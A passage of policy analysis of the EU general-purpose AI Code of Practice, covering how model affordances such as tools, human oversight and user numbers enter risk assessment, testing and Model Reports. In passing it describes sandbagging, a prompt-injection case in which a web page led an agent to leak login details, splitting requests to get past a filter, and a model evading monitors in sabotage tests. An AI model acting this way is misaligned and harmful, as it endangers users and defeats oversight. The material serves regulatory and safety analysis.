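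On its own, the word "potential" would let a signatory pick the items it finds interesting. Reading "minimum" to mean that every item is a source of systemic risk in every model makes little sense, because a model that only answers typed questions and has no connection to machinery doesn't pose a risk through access to physical systems.

The two can fit together if the minimum only sets what a signatory has to consider. The signatory would then go through all 13 items for each model, but could conclude, perhaps in a single line, that some contribute nothing. It would also look for similar factors that the list omits. One candidate is memory that persists between conversations, which the list does not name and which would let an agent pursue a plan over several weeks.

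The Code's rules of interpretation support this reading. Under recital (i), glossary terms have their glossary meaning, and signatories read every Commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Where Appendix 1 is unclear, they interpret it in good faith in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A company that relied on the word "potential" to skip an item that was an obvious danger for its model would have trouble showing good faith.

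There are two arguments for a looser reading. The first is that the glossary defines "including", while the appendix uses "include". This is weak because the third draft expressly extended its definitions to grammatical variations, and a reading based on the Code's purpose would do the same. The better argument comes from Measure 2.1, which tells signatories to analyse "relevant characteristics" of the risks they have compiled, "such as" their nature and sources. Because sources are only an example, a signatory could argue that it need not go through the list for a risk where the list adds nothing. The AI Office can settle the question, since signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with its guidance.

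### What the AI Act already contained

Under Article 56 of the Act, on codes of practice, a code should identify the sources of systemic risk where appropriate. Two other parts of the Act name several of these sources, which gave the drafters a starting point.

The first is Recital 110 (European Commission, *Recital 110*). Under the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. They are also influenced by conditions of misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, its level of autonomy, its access to tools, new or combined modalities (types of input and output, such as text and images), release and distribution strategies, the potential to remove guardrails, and "other factors". A later passage covers the effects of interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. Uuk, Gutierrez and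 colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, counted 16 sources of systemic risk in the whole recital.

The second is Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how well it adapts to new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. Recital 111 (reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*) summarises the annex in similar terms and adds the number of business and end users. Affordances can therefore help bring a model under the systemic-risk rules.

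Annex XIII of the AI Act lists access to tools as a consideration for evaluating *capabilities*, and Recital 110 mentions autonomy, tools, fairness and guardrails in one sentence. The overlap between the Code's lists therefore began in the Act, which did not separate what a model can do from what its surroundings let it do. The Code's drafters had to divide this material into three lists, and they revised some of their choices.

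The Act also influenced what the list leaves out. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic papers and found 50 sources of systemic risk. Some resemble items in Appendix 1.3.3, such as limited human oversight, opaque networks and high-speed operations. Others concern politics and markets, including races between developers, rivalry between states, dependence on a few providers and advertising as a business model. The Code omits these, probably because its list is about a single model and its setting. Access to tools comes first in the Code's list but is not one of the 50 sources. Uuk and colleagues describe their list as the result of a rapid first review, so this omission may reflect the papers they found more than the importance of tools.

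### How the list changed across three drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared in November 2024. The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission (2025), and the third on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Each had a section for affordances, headed "model affordances and socio-technical context" in the first draft, "model affordances and deployment context" in the second, and "model affordances and contextual factors" in the third. The final heading replaces "contextual factors" with "other systemic risk sources", but the opening sentence of Appendix 1.3 still refers to "contextual factors".

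The table compares the final items with the Act and the earlier drafts. "Present" means that a draft's affordances section had the item in much the same form.

| Final item | AI Act | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to tools, computing power, physical systems | Recital 110; Annex XIII(e) for tools | Tools only | Adds computing power and physical systems | Present |
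| 2. Scalability | Annex XIII(e) | Under capabilities | Under capabilities | Moves to this list |
| 3. Release and distribution | Recital 110 | Present | Present | Present |
| 4. Level of human oversight | Recital 110 and Annex XIII(e), as autonomy | "Human oversight" | Adds autonomy as an example | Present |
| 5. Removal of guardrails | Recital 110 | Present | Present | Now a "vulnerability" |
| 6. Exfiltration | Recital 110, only as "model security" | Present | Present | Present |
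| 7. Infrastructure security | Recital 110, only as "model security" | "Lack of reliability and security", under propensities | Same | Separate item on this list |
| 8. Number of users | Recital 110, as reach; Annex XIII(f) and (g) | Present | Present | Adds users of AI systems built on the model |
| 9. Offence-defence balance | Recital 110, loosely, as "conditions of misuse" | Present | Present | Present |
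| 10. Vulnerable environment | No direct equivalent | Society only | Adds the natural environment | "Specific environment" |
| 11. Explainability | No direct equivalent | Present | Present | Present |
| 12. Interactions with other AI | Recital 110, as "effects of interaction" | Absent | New | Present |
| 13. Inappropriate use | Recital 110, loosely, as "conditions of misuse" | Absent | "Model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures" | "Inadequate use" |

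Most of the recital's factors stayed in the Code. Reliability and fairness became the propensities "lack of performance reliability" and "discriminatory bias". Modalities were on the affordances list in the first two drafts, but the third listed them as a capability, the ability to process several types of data. The second draft dropped "feedback loops" in the use of data, models and their outputs, and the third dropped "technology readiness", meaning how mature the technology is for a particular application.

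Scalability moved from the capabilities to the affordances, the opposite direction to modalities. The first draft listed "autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks" among the capabilities, closely following Annex XIII(e). The third draft moved scalability to the affordances, which makes sense because the number of copies of a model that can run at once depends mainly on the available computers. Autonomy stayed among the capabilities, and the final text calls it "capabilities to operate autonomously", which makes it clearer that this entry is about skill and not permission.

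The third draft also added the capabilities to use tools and to control physical systems, alongside the access entries already in the second draft. Two of the pairs in the earlier table therefore date from the third draft. In their summary of changes, the drafters wrote only that they had refined the section and added descriptions and examples. They did not explain there why they moved individual items.

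The final list differs little from the third draft. The drafters changed "lack of infrastructure security" to "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" and added "appropriate" to the explainability item too. The addition matters for explainability because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so the unqualified item would apply to every model. With the new wording, a signatory can argue that the available explanations are good enough for the purpose.

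The surrounding obligations became looser. In the second draft, signatories committed to "considering" the listed sources when they analysed a risk. The third draft required a scenario for each risk that included the risk's sources, based on "at least" the listed ones. In the final text, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios without specifying what they contain, and the words "at least" are gone. The drafters also added "non-exhaustive" to the opening of Appendix 1.3. The remaining minimum depends on the word "include" and its glossary meaning, which is much less obvious than "at least". The third draft's affordances section did not use the word "include".

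### How to count a model's users

Item 8, the number of users, is harder to measure than it looks, as Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) show in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which does not necessarily share their views. The study examines whether reach should help decide which models count as posing systemic risk, but a signatory that has to consider user numbers can also use its method.

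They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question or uploading a document for analysis. Someone who reads an article a model wrote, or whose email passes through an AI spam filter, does not count. Including such people would put nearly every internet user within reach of the major models, so the number would no longer distinguish one model from another.

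Their measure depends on how people access the model. For a website or app with accounts, it is the number of users who send more than *N* requests to a particular model within a period *T*, such as a month. They suggest setting *N* above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. If no account is needed, the operator counts unique internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several. For an API, the operator counts the customers who send more than *N* requests.

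Counting API customers can greatly understate how many people use a model, because one customer's account can serve any number of people. Suppose a developer has 5,000 API customers. One runs a translation app with 3 million monthly users, another runs a chat assistant with 200,000, and the rest use the model only for their own work. The developer would count 5,000 users, but about 3.2 million people would be using the model.

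Röttger and colleagues propose combining the two counts. Every company that offers people access to a model, whether or not it developed the model, would report its monthly user numbers to the authority, which would add them up for each model. The total would count some people twice, such as those who use both the translation app and the assistant, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible. Companies with few users would be exempt, but a small company with many users would still have to report. The reporting threshold might be in the thousands of users, which the researchers expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach might become relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users.

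They rejected simpler methods. Download counts, search volume and news coverage measure popularity rather than use, and don't show use within the EU. Surveys fail because people usually know that they use ChatGPT but not which model it runs.

The proposal depends on reports from many companies, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand them. A signatory has no such reporting system. Since the third draft, item 8 has included people who use an AI system with the model inside it, whom an API provider can't see. The provider can ask its customers or estimate the number of users, and the Code does not prescribe a method. The third draft also dropped the second draft's separate duty to document user numbers. The drafters explained that the Act did not require it and that signatories with proprietary models probably kept such figures already. For the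 API provider in the example, those figures would be the 5,000.

Annex XIII(f) uses a cruder measure, the number of registered business users established in the EU. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 of them have access to it. Because this counts businesses and not individual users, the developer in the example would fall below the threshold even with 3.2 million users.

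User numbers are also a poor guide to some of the most dangerous uses. The agent at the water utility has perhaps a dozen users. Röttger and colleagues recognise that a model may pose systemic risk because it runs in a critical setting, such as infrastructure or healthcare, but leave this out of their definition. The Code covers this case through access to physical systems and the vulnerability of the environment.

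Röttger and colleagues are concerned with gradual risks. A chat assistant with a slight political or cultural bias has little effect on any one person, but it might shift public opinion if millions of people consult it. They consider such effects less severe than a catastrophic cyberattack but almost certainly already happening, and they stress that a model doesn't have to be near the frontier to cause them. They found that reach had no prominent role in the third draft. The final text gives it slightly more weight, since Appendix 1.2.2 now includes "reach-dependent" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. But Appendix 1.2.1 still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A large number of users can therefore make a frontier model's risk more serious, but a bias that any popular chatbot might have would not become a systemic risk under the Code just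 because many people use it.

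## How do affordances enter the assessment before a model is released?

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. Under recital (b) of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, this assessment is about a model and not an AI system, but it should still consider the model's "reasonably foreseeable" surroundings because they influence its effects, for example by making safeguards more or less effective.

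If a provider's filter blocks requests for help with a cyberattack but checks each request separately, a customer's software may get the whole job past it by splitting the job into twenty small requests. A provider that tested the filter only in its own chat window would overestimate how well it works.

Signatories "recognise" the principles in the recitals, while the Measures set out what they "will" do, so Recital (b) guides how the Measures are read but adds no separate requirement. The Code's glossary does not define "reasonably foreseeable". In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) called on the AI Office to explain exactly what a provider must do to consider "foreseeable" integration into agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* names some provisions that cover the use of models as agents, including three items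 on the affordances list (access to tools, human oversight and interactions with other AI) and the second paragraph of Appendix 3.2, on test conditions. The Commission calls its considerations on agents preliminary.

### Two tracks for identifying risks

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Measure 2.1 has two tracks. In one, the signatory identifies risks itself. It lists risks that the model might cause, based on the areas of harm that the Act names in its definition of systemic risk. The examples it must draw on include major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure. It then analyses characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and sources, and decides which risks are systemic. The signatory considers the 13 items in Appendix 1.3.3 at this step. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reads this step as requiring providers to consider affordances, such as the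 degree of human oversight, as well as capabilities.

Affordances can put a risk on a provider's list, but they cannot make it systemic by themselves. In setup C, an engineering firm connects an agent to a water utility's pumps. The model's provider might list "a major accident in the water supply", with access to physical systems and a low level of human oversight as sources of that risk. But the risk counts as systemic only if it also meets the Act's definition, which requires large effects that are specific to frontier capabilities. One burst main in one town does not qualify. The case for calling the risk systemic is much stronger if the firm sells the same agent to 300 utilities and only a frontier model can run their pumps unaided.

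The other track consists of the four specified risks, which every signatory must assess for every model. The signatory does not first check whether the sources of these risks are present, because the drafters already considered the sources in general when they chose the four. A model that only answers typed questions therefore gets a loss-of-control assessment, just as an agent with a payment card does. This prevents a signatory from dropping a specified risk by pointing to a restricted setup. It also means that affordances have no fixed place in identifying the four most serious risks and have to enter the assessment later.

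| Step | What the signatory does | Where affordances come in |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1, own search | Lists possible risks and decides which are systemic | In the analysis of risk sources |
| Measure 2.1, specified risks | Adopts the four risks in Appendix 1.4 | Nowhere |
| Measure 2.2 | Writes scenarios for each risk | Only if the signatory includes them |
| Measure 3.1 | Gathers information not tied to one model | Through market analyses, incident records and interviews |
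| Measure 3.2, Appendix 3 | Tests the model | Among the things to assess, and in the conditions of the test |
| Measure 3.3 | Models how harm could come about | Through the scenarios and test results |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimates probability and severity | Through everything gathered so far |

### Scenarios decide who the attacker is

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence requiring signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail. For cyber offence, one scenario might have a lone criminal asking a chat window to improve malicious code. Another might have an organised group running the model as an agent, with hacking tools and a large budget. Only the second involves many affordances, and no rule expressly requires the provider to write it.

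The strength of the later tests depends on the attackers chosen for the scenarios. Measure 3.1 gives some protection against scenarios that are too mild, because it requires signatories to search for information relevant to the risk, through methods such as market analyses, incident databases and expert interviews, and to use it in designing the tests. If the trade press reports that utilities have begun to connect AI agents to their pumps, a diligent provider will find those reports in this search.

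### Appendix 3.2 and the conditions of testing

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" lets signatories concentrate on capabilities. Appendix 3.2 sets firmer rules on elicitation, the technical work of bringing out the most a model can do. Signatories must minimise the chance that their tests miss a capability, and the chance that the model deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). The appendix suggests adapting the computing power available during the test, the rate limits, the scaffold and the tools, along with further training and better prompts. Most of these are affordances, which testers change to find out what the model can do.

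The second paragraph of the appendix sets two minimum conditions.

Tests must match what the misusers in a given scenario could get out of the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain intrusion in 2 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A provider that makes ten attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing only failures. At about $85 an attempt, The Decoder's figure for one of AISI's long test runs, a criminal group with $10,000 could make 117 attempts and would have a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To match this group, the provider has to make many more attempts, or measure the success rate of each step well enough to calculate the group's chance of success. Ten attempts may be enough if the scenario involves a teenager with a free account.

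The tests must also match the expected use context, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". This condition is about the products in which people will ordinarily use the model, and so it also covers accidents. The provider's picture of the context must be informed by two groups of integrations:

- (a) those "planned or considered for the model";
- (b) those currently used for similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

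Point (a) clearly covers the provider's own product plans. Whether it covers a customer's plans is less clear, because the wording does not specify who does the planning. Unlike point (b), point (a) does not require the signatory to know of the integration. The drafters probably had the provider's own plans in mind, because a provider cannot test for plans it does not know about. But a customer's project would still fit the words "considered for the model" if the customer described it to the provider during early access.

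Point (b) is broader, because the similar model may belong to a competitor. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory assumes to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Read strictly, this definition makes point (b) hard to apply to the models that matter most. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest cyber range and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so their cyber capabilities are hardly similar. Even so, a provider in that position would have a weak case for ignoring the older model's integrations when it assesses the newer one. Many customers will switch from one to the other, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. A provider that expects its customers to upgrade is also surely "considering" those integrations under point (a).

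It is also unclear what a provider must do to "exclude" a similar use. A technical barrier should be enough, but a ban in the terms of service may not be, since customers can ignore it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot keep a general-purpose AI system out of the high-risk category with a disclaimer alone if its other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines do not concern the Code, but the AI Office could reason in the same way.

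The duty to match the use context covers only contexts the provider knows about, so a provider that asks its customers few questions has fewer contexts to match. Measure 3.1 and recital (b) both work against this incentive, but Appendix 3.2 does not apply the familiar legal standard of what a company *should* have known.

Reports published in the Code's first months contain more about misusers than about products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' publications with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving models tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts, mainly in tests for cyberattacks, weapons and automated AI research. The Institute found nothing on the subject from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. None of the entries describes a test designed to match a particular commercial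 product. Signatories also report to the AI Office in confidence, so the Office may have more information.

### How well a test predicts the world outside it

Appendix 3.1 requires external validity, which the glossary describes as the quality that lets test results represent the model's behaviour "outside the evaluation environment". A signatory may show it by documenting the test environment, how that environment differs from the real one, and how varied the test settings were. For example, a provider that tests a purchasing agent in a simulated shop could record that real shops have slower websites, dishonest sellers and customers who change their minds.

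Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three scaffolds, to measure how much the scaffolds changed their scores. The study scored 60,112 answers. The average safety score fell by only 0.8 percentage points in a scaffold where the model alternated between reasoning and acting, and by the same amount in one where several agents worked together. It fell by 7.3 points in the third scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate calls to the model.

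The averages hid large differences between models. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration.

However, the drop came largely from the scaffold usually losing the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, so the model answered them as though they were open-ended. Even without a scaffold, changing the question format and the matching scoring method moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The benchmarks also measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusals, none of which is among the four specified risks. The study is therefore good evidence that a score from one configuration may not carry over to another, but it does little to show that scaffolds make models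 dangerous. This complicates Appendix 3.2, which refers to "the expected use context" in the singular, because a provider could test one typical scaffold thoroughly and still know little about the others.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Code's own categories by sorting 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks. They tested 18 models on each item in four altered wordings or framings, and also in a simulated workplace with standing instructions, invented documents, an earlier conversation and pressure to finish a task. They then compared each model's average score with its worst case, meaning its lowest score on each item. A model that scores 95 on four versions of an item and 20 on the fifth averages 80, but its worst case is 20. Across the 18 models, worst-case scores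 were 14 to 37 points below the averages.

Some of that gap is arithmetic, since the lowest of five scores can never exceed their average. In a blind check, a human rater judged that 17 percent of the altered items no longer tested the same harm. The simulated workplace was also only text, so the experiment varied the story around the model more than what the model could access. The experiment still shows that an average over several settings can hide one in which the model behaves badly. When a signatory documents how varied its tests were, the AI Office would learn more from separate results for each setting than from one combined score.

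### Setups B and C under these rules

In setup B, the provider itself planned the integration, so point (a) applies and the tests must give the model equivalent access to email, the web and a payment card. A simulated inbox and a dummy card are enough. If users can turn off the confirmation step, the expected use context includes agents that pay without approval, and the provider should test that version too.

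The condition about misusers adds other tests, such as one in which a fraudster uses the agent to write to thousands of people. Outsiders may also try to hijack an honest user's agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in which an attacker hid instructions in a web page. An agent visiting the page for its user followed the instructions and sent the user's login details to an outside server.

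The provider does not have to test for ordinary mistakes, such as booking a flight for the wrong day, because Measure 3.2 requires tests only for systemic risks. It also does not have to test the model with tools that users attach themselves, unless it knows that people do this with similar products.

For setup C, the answer depends on what the provider knows before release:

| What the provider knows | Does Appendix 3.2 require a matching test? |
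|---|---|
| The firm described its pump agent during early access | Probably, as an integration "considered for the model" |
| The firm already runs the agent on a similar model | Yes, unless the provider can exclude a similar use of its own |
| Utilities use AI agents, but the provider knows no details | Unclear; a rough simulation would be the cautious choice |
| Nothing | No |

Even when a provider has to test a model for use in a water utility, it does not have to rebuild the utility. The test has to match the context, with "equivalent" tool access, but the integrations only "inform" it. A simulated pump station with a few controls could be enough if the provider documents how it differs from a real one. The duty also applies only to systemic risks, so a provider that has decided an accident in the water supply is not systemic can concentrate on the four specified risks.

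Some of those tests will be relevant to the utility anyway. Cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure, so the provider has to find out whether an attacker with good tools could use the model to break into industrial controls. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. But none of this testing would show how the model acts when the utility's own staff put it in charge and the manual in its database is out of date.

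Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular combination of agent, tools and environment, so they have to keep assessing risks after release. Similarly, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on real use complements tests done before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

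### From test results to an estimate

In risk modelling under Measure 3.3, the signatory builds on the scenarios to specify the pathways by which a risk might turn into harm. Under Measure 3.4, the signatory then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. An affordance can change these estimates considerably.

Suppose 100,000 agents in setup B visit a web page with hidden instructions to send out their users' passwords. If the model obeys in 1 percent of cases, 1,000 agents try to send a password. If users must approve each outgoing message and catch 95 percent of the bad ones, 50 passwords get out. Without the approval step, all 1,000 do. The model's propensity to obey is the same in both cases, but the lower level of human oversight makes the harm twenty times greater.

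The Code does not require figures like these. A signatory may express its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", which might be applied to both 50 stolen passwords and 1,000. It may also give a range of probabilities and a range of losses in euros, which would show the difference.

Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods for modelling and estimating risk, but according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), comprehensive modelling of AI risk is still at an early stage, and researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately. Most of the structured work on scenarios concerns safety cases. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A general-purpose model has no single environment, so its provider has to assume one, and the conclusion is only as reliable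 as that assumption.

### The same items as safeguards

If the assessment finds that a risk is not acceptable, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. Many of its options for doing so remove affordances. Under Measure 4.2, it can keep the model off the market or restrict its release, for example through licences and usage rules. Measure 5.1 gives staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. The provider may at first open its API only to vetted users and withhold the downloadable weights, then widen access as monitoring results come in. "Release and distribution strategies" is also item 3 on the list of risk sources, because the way a model is released can increase risk as well as reduce it.

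Item 12, interactions with other AI, also has a counterpart in Measure 5.1, which suggests techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification and special communication protocols. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that providers have no guidance for cases where agents together cause harm although no single output is harmful.

Measure 5.1 does not mention withholding tools, but it lists only examples, and a provider can release a model without a browser or a payment function. The security rules come closer to restricting tools. Appendix 4.4 requires measures such as sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, to stop a model from copying itself out of storage.

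Withholding a tool works only where the provider controls the software around the model. In setup B, the provider can remove the payment card. In setup C, the engineering firm writes its own software to turn the model's text output into pump commands, so the provider has no pump tool to remove. Instead, it can refuse the firm access to the model or train the model to decline such work.

Under Appendix 3.3, signatories must test how well their safety mitigations work, and the more the decision to release depends on a mitigation, the more thorough the testing must be. If a provider accepts a risk because only vetted laboratories can use the model for certain biological work, it has to consider whether others could obtain a laboratory's login and whether the vetting will remain reliable as the number of customers grows. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under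 the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk have largely concentrated on the standard public release and have given less consistent attention to special programmes for trusted users. Such programmes limit who can use a model, but they may give those people a version with fewer restrictions, which needs its own assessment.

### What the first Model Report must contain

The signatory reports the outcome to the AI Office in its Model Report. Several required entries concern affordances or the products that the provider has in mind:

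- a high-level description of the model's affordances, along with its architecture, capabilities and propensities, and how these differ from the provider's other models (Measure 7.1(1));
- how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it (Measure 7.1(2));
- the versions on offer, with the differences in their safeguards and risks (Measure 7.1(3));
- the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold (Measure 7.2(2));
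- what the provider has assumed, and what it is unsure of, regarding people's use of the model and the AI systems that companies will build on it (Measure 7.3(1)(b));
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited (Measure 7.3(1)(d));
- how the testers elicited the model, and how its scores compare across test settings (Measure 7.3(1)(e)).

The entry on assumptions is the only one that deals directly with other companies' products. In a useful version for setup C, the provider would state that it assumed a person would approve every command to industrial equipment, and that it does not know how many customers work this way. The AI Office could then check whether the tests support the assumption and how the risk estimate changes without it. But a provider could also write that it expects customers to follow its terms of use, which is also an assumption.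 Measure 7.3 sets no minimum level of detail, although under recital (c) the detail should be proportionate to the risk.

Under Measure 10.1, the signatory keeps a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, as far as it is aware, and gives it to the AI Office on request. The report does not have to list the products that contain the model.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that safety assessments rest on decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. The objection is too strong for signatories, because Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and their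 justifications for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method, and to provide these to the AI Office on request. The objection does hold for the public, and the Office has to know enough to ask for this information.

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version. The interim report must give the reasons for accepting the risks, including the conditions under which those reasons would fail. It can omit the description of affordances and the assumptions about integration, so the Office may not see them until three weeks after release.

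The public may never see which affordances a provider assumed in its assessment. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. CSET criticises this limit because it significantly reduces outside scrutiny. For example, an engineering firm planning to connect the model to a water utility's pumps may not learn that the provider assumed a human operator would approve each command.

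## When does a new tool or more autonomy require a new assessment?

A model that gains a web browser after release remains the same model under the Code. According to the glossary in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, one model may have many versions, which can differ in their fine-tuning, their safeguards or the tools they can use. A provider therefore does not have to treat a model as new, with its own first Model Report, each time it gains a tool.

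The version with the new tool still needs assessment. Where the Code deals with assessing and mitigating risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A provider that has assessed only the plain chat version of its model cannot simply apply the result to a version that can use a payment card.

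The word has a narrower meaning where the Code compares models with each other. There it means a single version, so the provider has to compare the version that has the card separately from the version that doesn't.

### Checks between full assessments

The lighter tests at "trigger points" continue throughout a model's life. Signatories justify their choice of trigger points in the Framework, and Measure 1.2 lets them define these by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it runs) or affordances. For example, one provider might test every three months, and another before any version of its model can spend money.

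These tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so a quick automated check is enough. Before connecting a model to email, for example, a provider could run it overnight in a few hundred simulated inboxes, some containing malicious instructions. Depending on the results, the provider then broadens or deepens the assessment or carries out a full one.

Affordances are only one suggested way to define a trigger point. If a provider tied every trigger point to training compute, connecting a finished model to a browser would not trigger a test, because doing so requires no training. The provider would have to justify that choice in the Framework, which the AI Office receives.

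OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparable check, although it refers to OpenAI's own safety framework, not the Code. Before OpenAI's staff could use the model widely as a coding agent, it had to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended, and it went through a period of restricted use. Wider access was enough to trigger the check, even without a change to the model's training.

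Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor the model after release and gather information about its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". As in Measure 3.2, the "and/or" appears to let a provider leave affordances out. But one purpose of monitoring is to show whether the Model Report needs an update, and new tools are among the reasons to update it. A provider would need to keep track of new tools to fulfil that purpose.

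The monitoring duty is clearer for the provider's own products. A signatory that offers or uses AI systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. In setup B, the provider must therefore monitor the model as part of its own agent, which has an inbox and a payment card. For other companies' systems, Measure 3.5 only gives examples of methods that signatories must take into account, such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and software repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

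Monitoring can also miss things. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, looking for behaviour that departs from what people intended. The model's system card also reports that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. A lack of alerts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that could not evade monitors, though the test result does not mean that the model hides anything in ordinary use.

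Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with respect to each systemic risk, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. If a terminal, which lets the model run commands, makes one version the best at cyberattacks, the evaluators should receive that version. However, a provider may grant access through an API, which might lack tools the model has in the provider's own app.

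### When the Model Report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. It gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions under which the provider said its justification would fail has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, access to additional tools or more inference compute.
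3. The model's use or its integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one.
5. New developments have weakened the tests behind the report, greatly improved the available test methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially wrong.

Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever these conditions are met, so the provider can't just edit a few pages of the old report. After giving the model a payment card, the provider could probably reuse its results on whether the model can explain how to make a pathogen, but it would need to reassess loss of control. The new report includes a changelog that explains how and why it differs from the old one.

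The deadline for an update depends on what triggered it. If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model that the provider offers on the market, the provider must finish both the assessment and the report before offering it. Otherwise, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for the update. The AI Office receives the update within five business days of the company's internal approval, or up to 15 business days late on the same terms as a first report. The Office does not have to approve the change, so users may have a new tool before the Office has read the assessment.

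The better reading is that the stricter deadline applies when a provider itself adds a tool, such as email, to its app. The glossary distinguishes versions of a model by their tools, and Measure 7.6 treats access to additional tools as a change in the model's affordances. The provider can also assess the tool before users get it. A provider might argue that adding email changes an AI system and leaves the model alone, and Recital (b), which limits the chapter to providers of models, gives this some support.

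The examples in Measure 7.6(2) cover only training, tools and compute, not greater autonomy. Removing an approval step should still count as a change in affordances, even if "affordances" is read narrowly as connections and permissions, because the model may now act without approval it previously needed. Growth in the number of users fits that reading less well, but it is a change in the model's use under Measure 7.6(3).

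### What "materially" leaves open

The Code does not define "materially", but its test concerns the justification in the provider's latest report. The provider should therefore compare the model with what that report assumed, not with the previous version of the model. Otherwise small changes could add up unnoticed. For example, nine changes that each raise the estimated probability of harm by 8 percent would together about double it (1.08^9 ≈ 2).

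Adding the same tool can be a material change for one provider and not for another. Suppose one company tested its model before release with a browser, a payment card and a large computing budget, and accepted the risk on that basis. Adding a browser later barely changes its justification. Another company accepted the risk of losing control of its model because the model could only produce text. Adding a browser removes that company's main reason for accepting the risk. Thorough testing before release therefore gives a provider more freedom to add tools afterwards.

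Measure 7.6 also sets a fixed schedule for models that are among a provider's most capable on the market. The AI Office must receive an updated report on them at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the justification. There are three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
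- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

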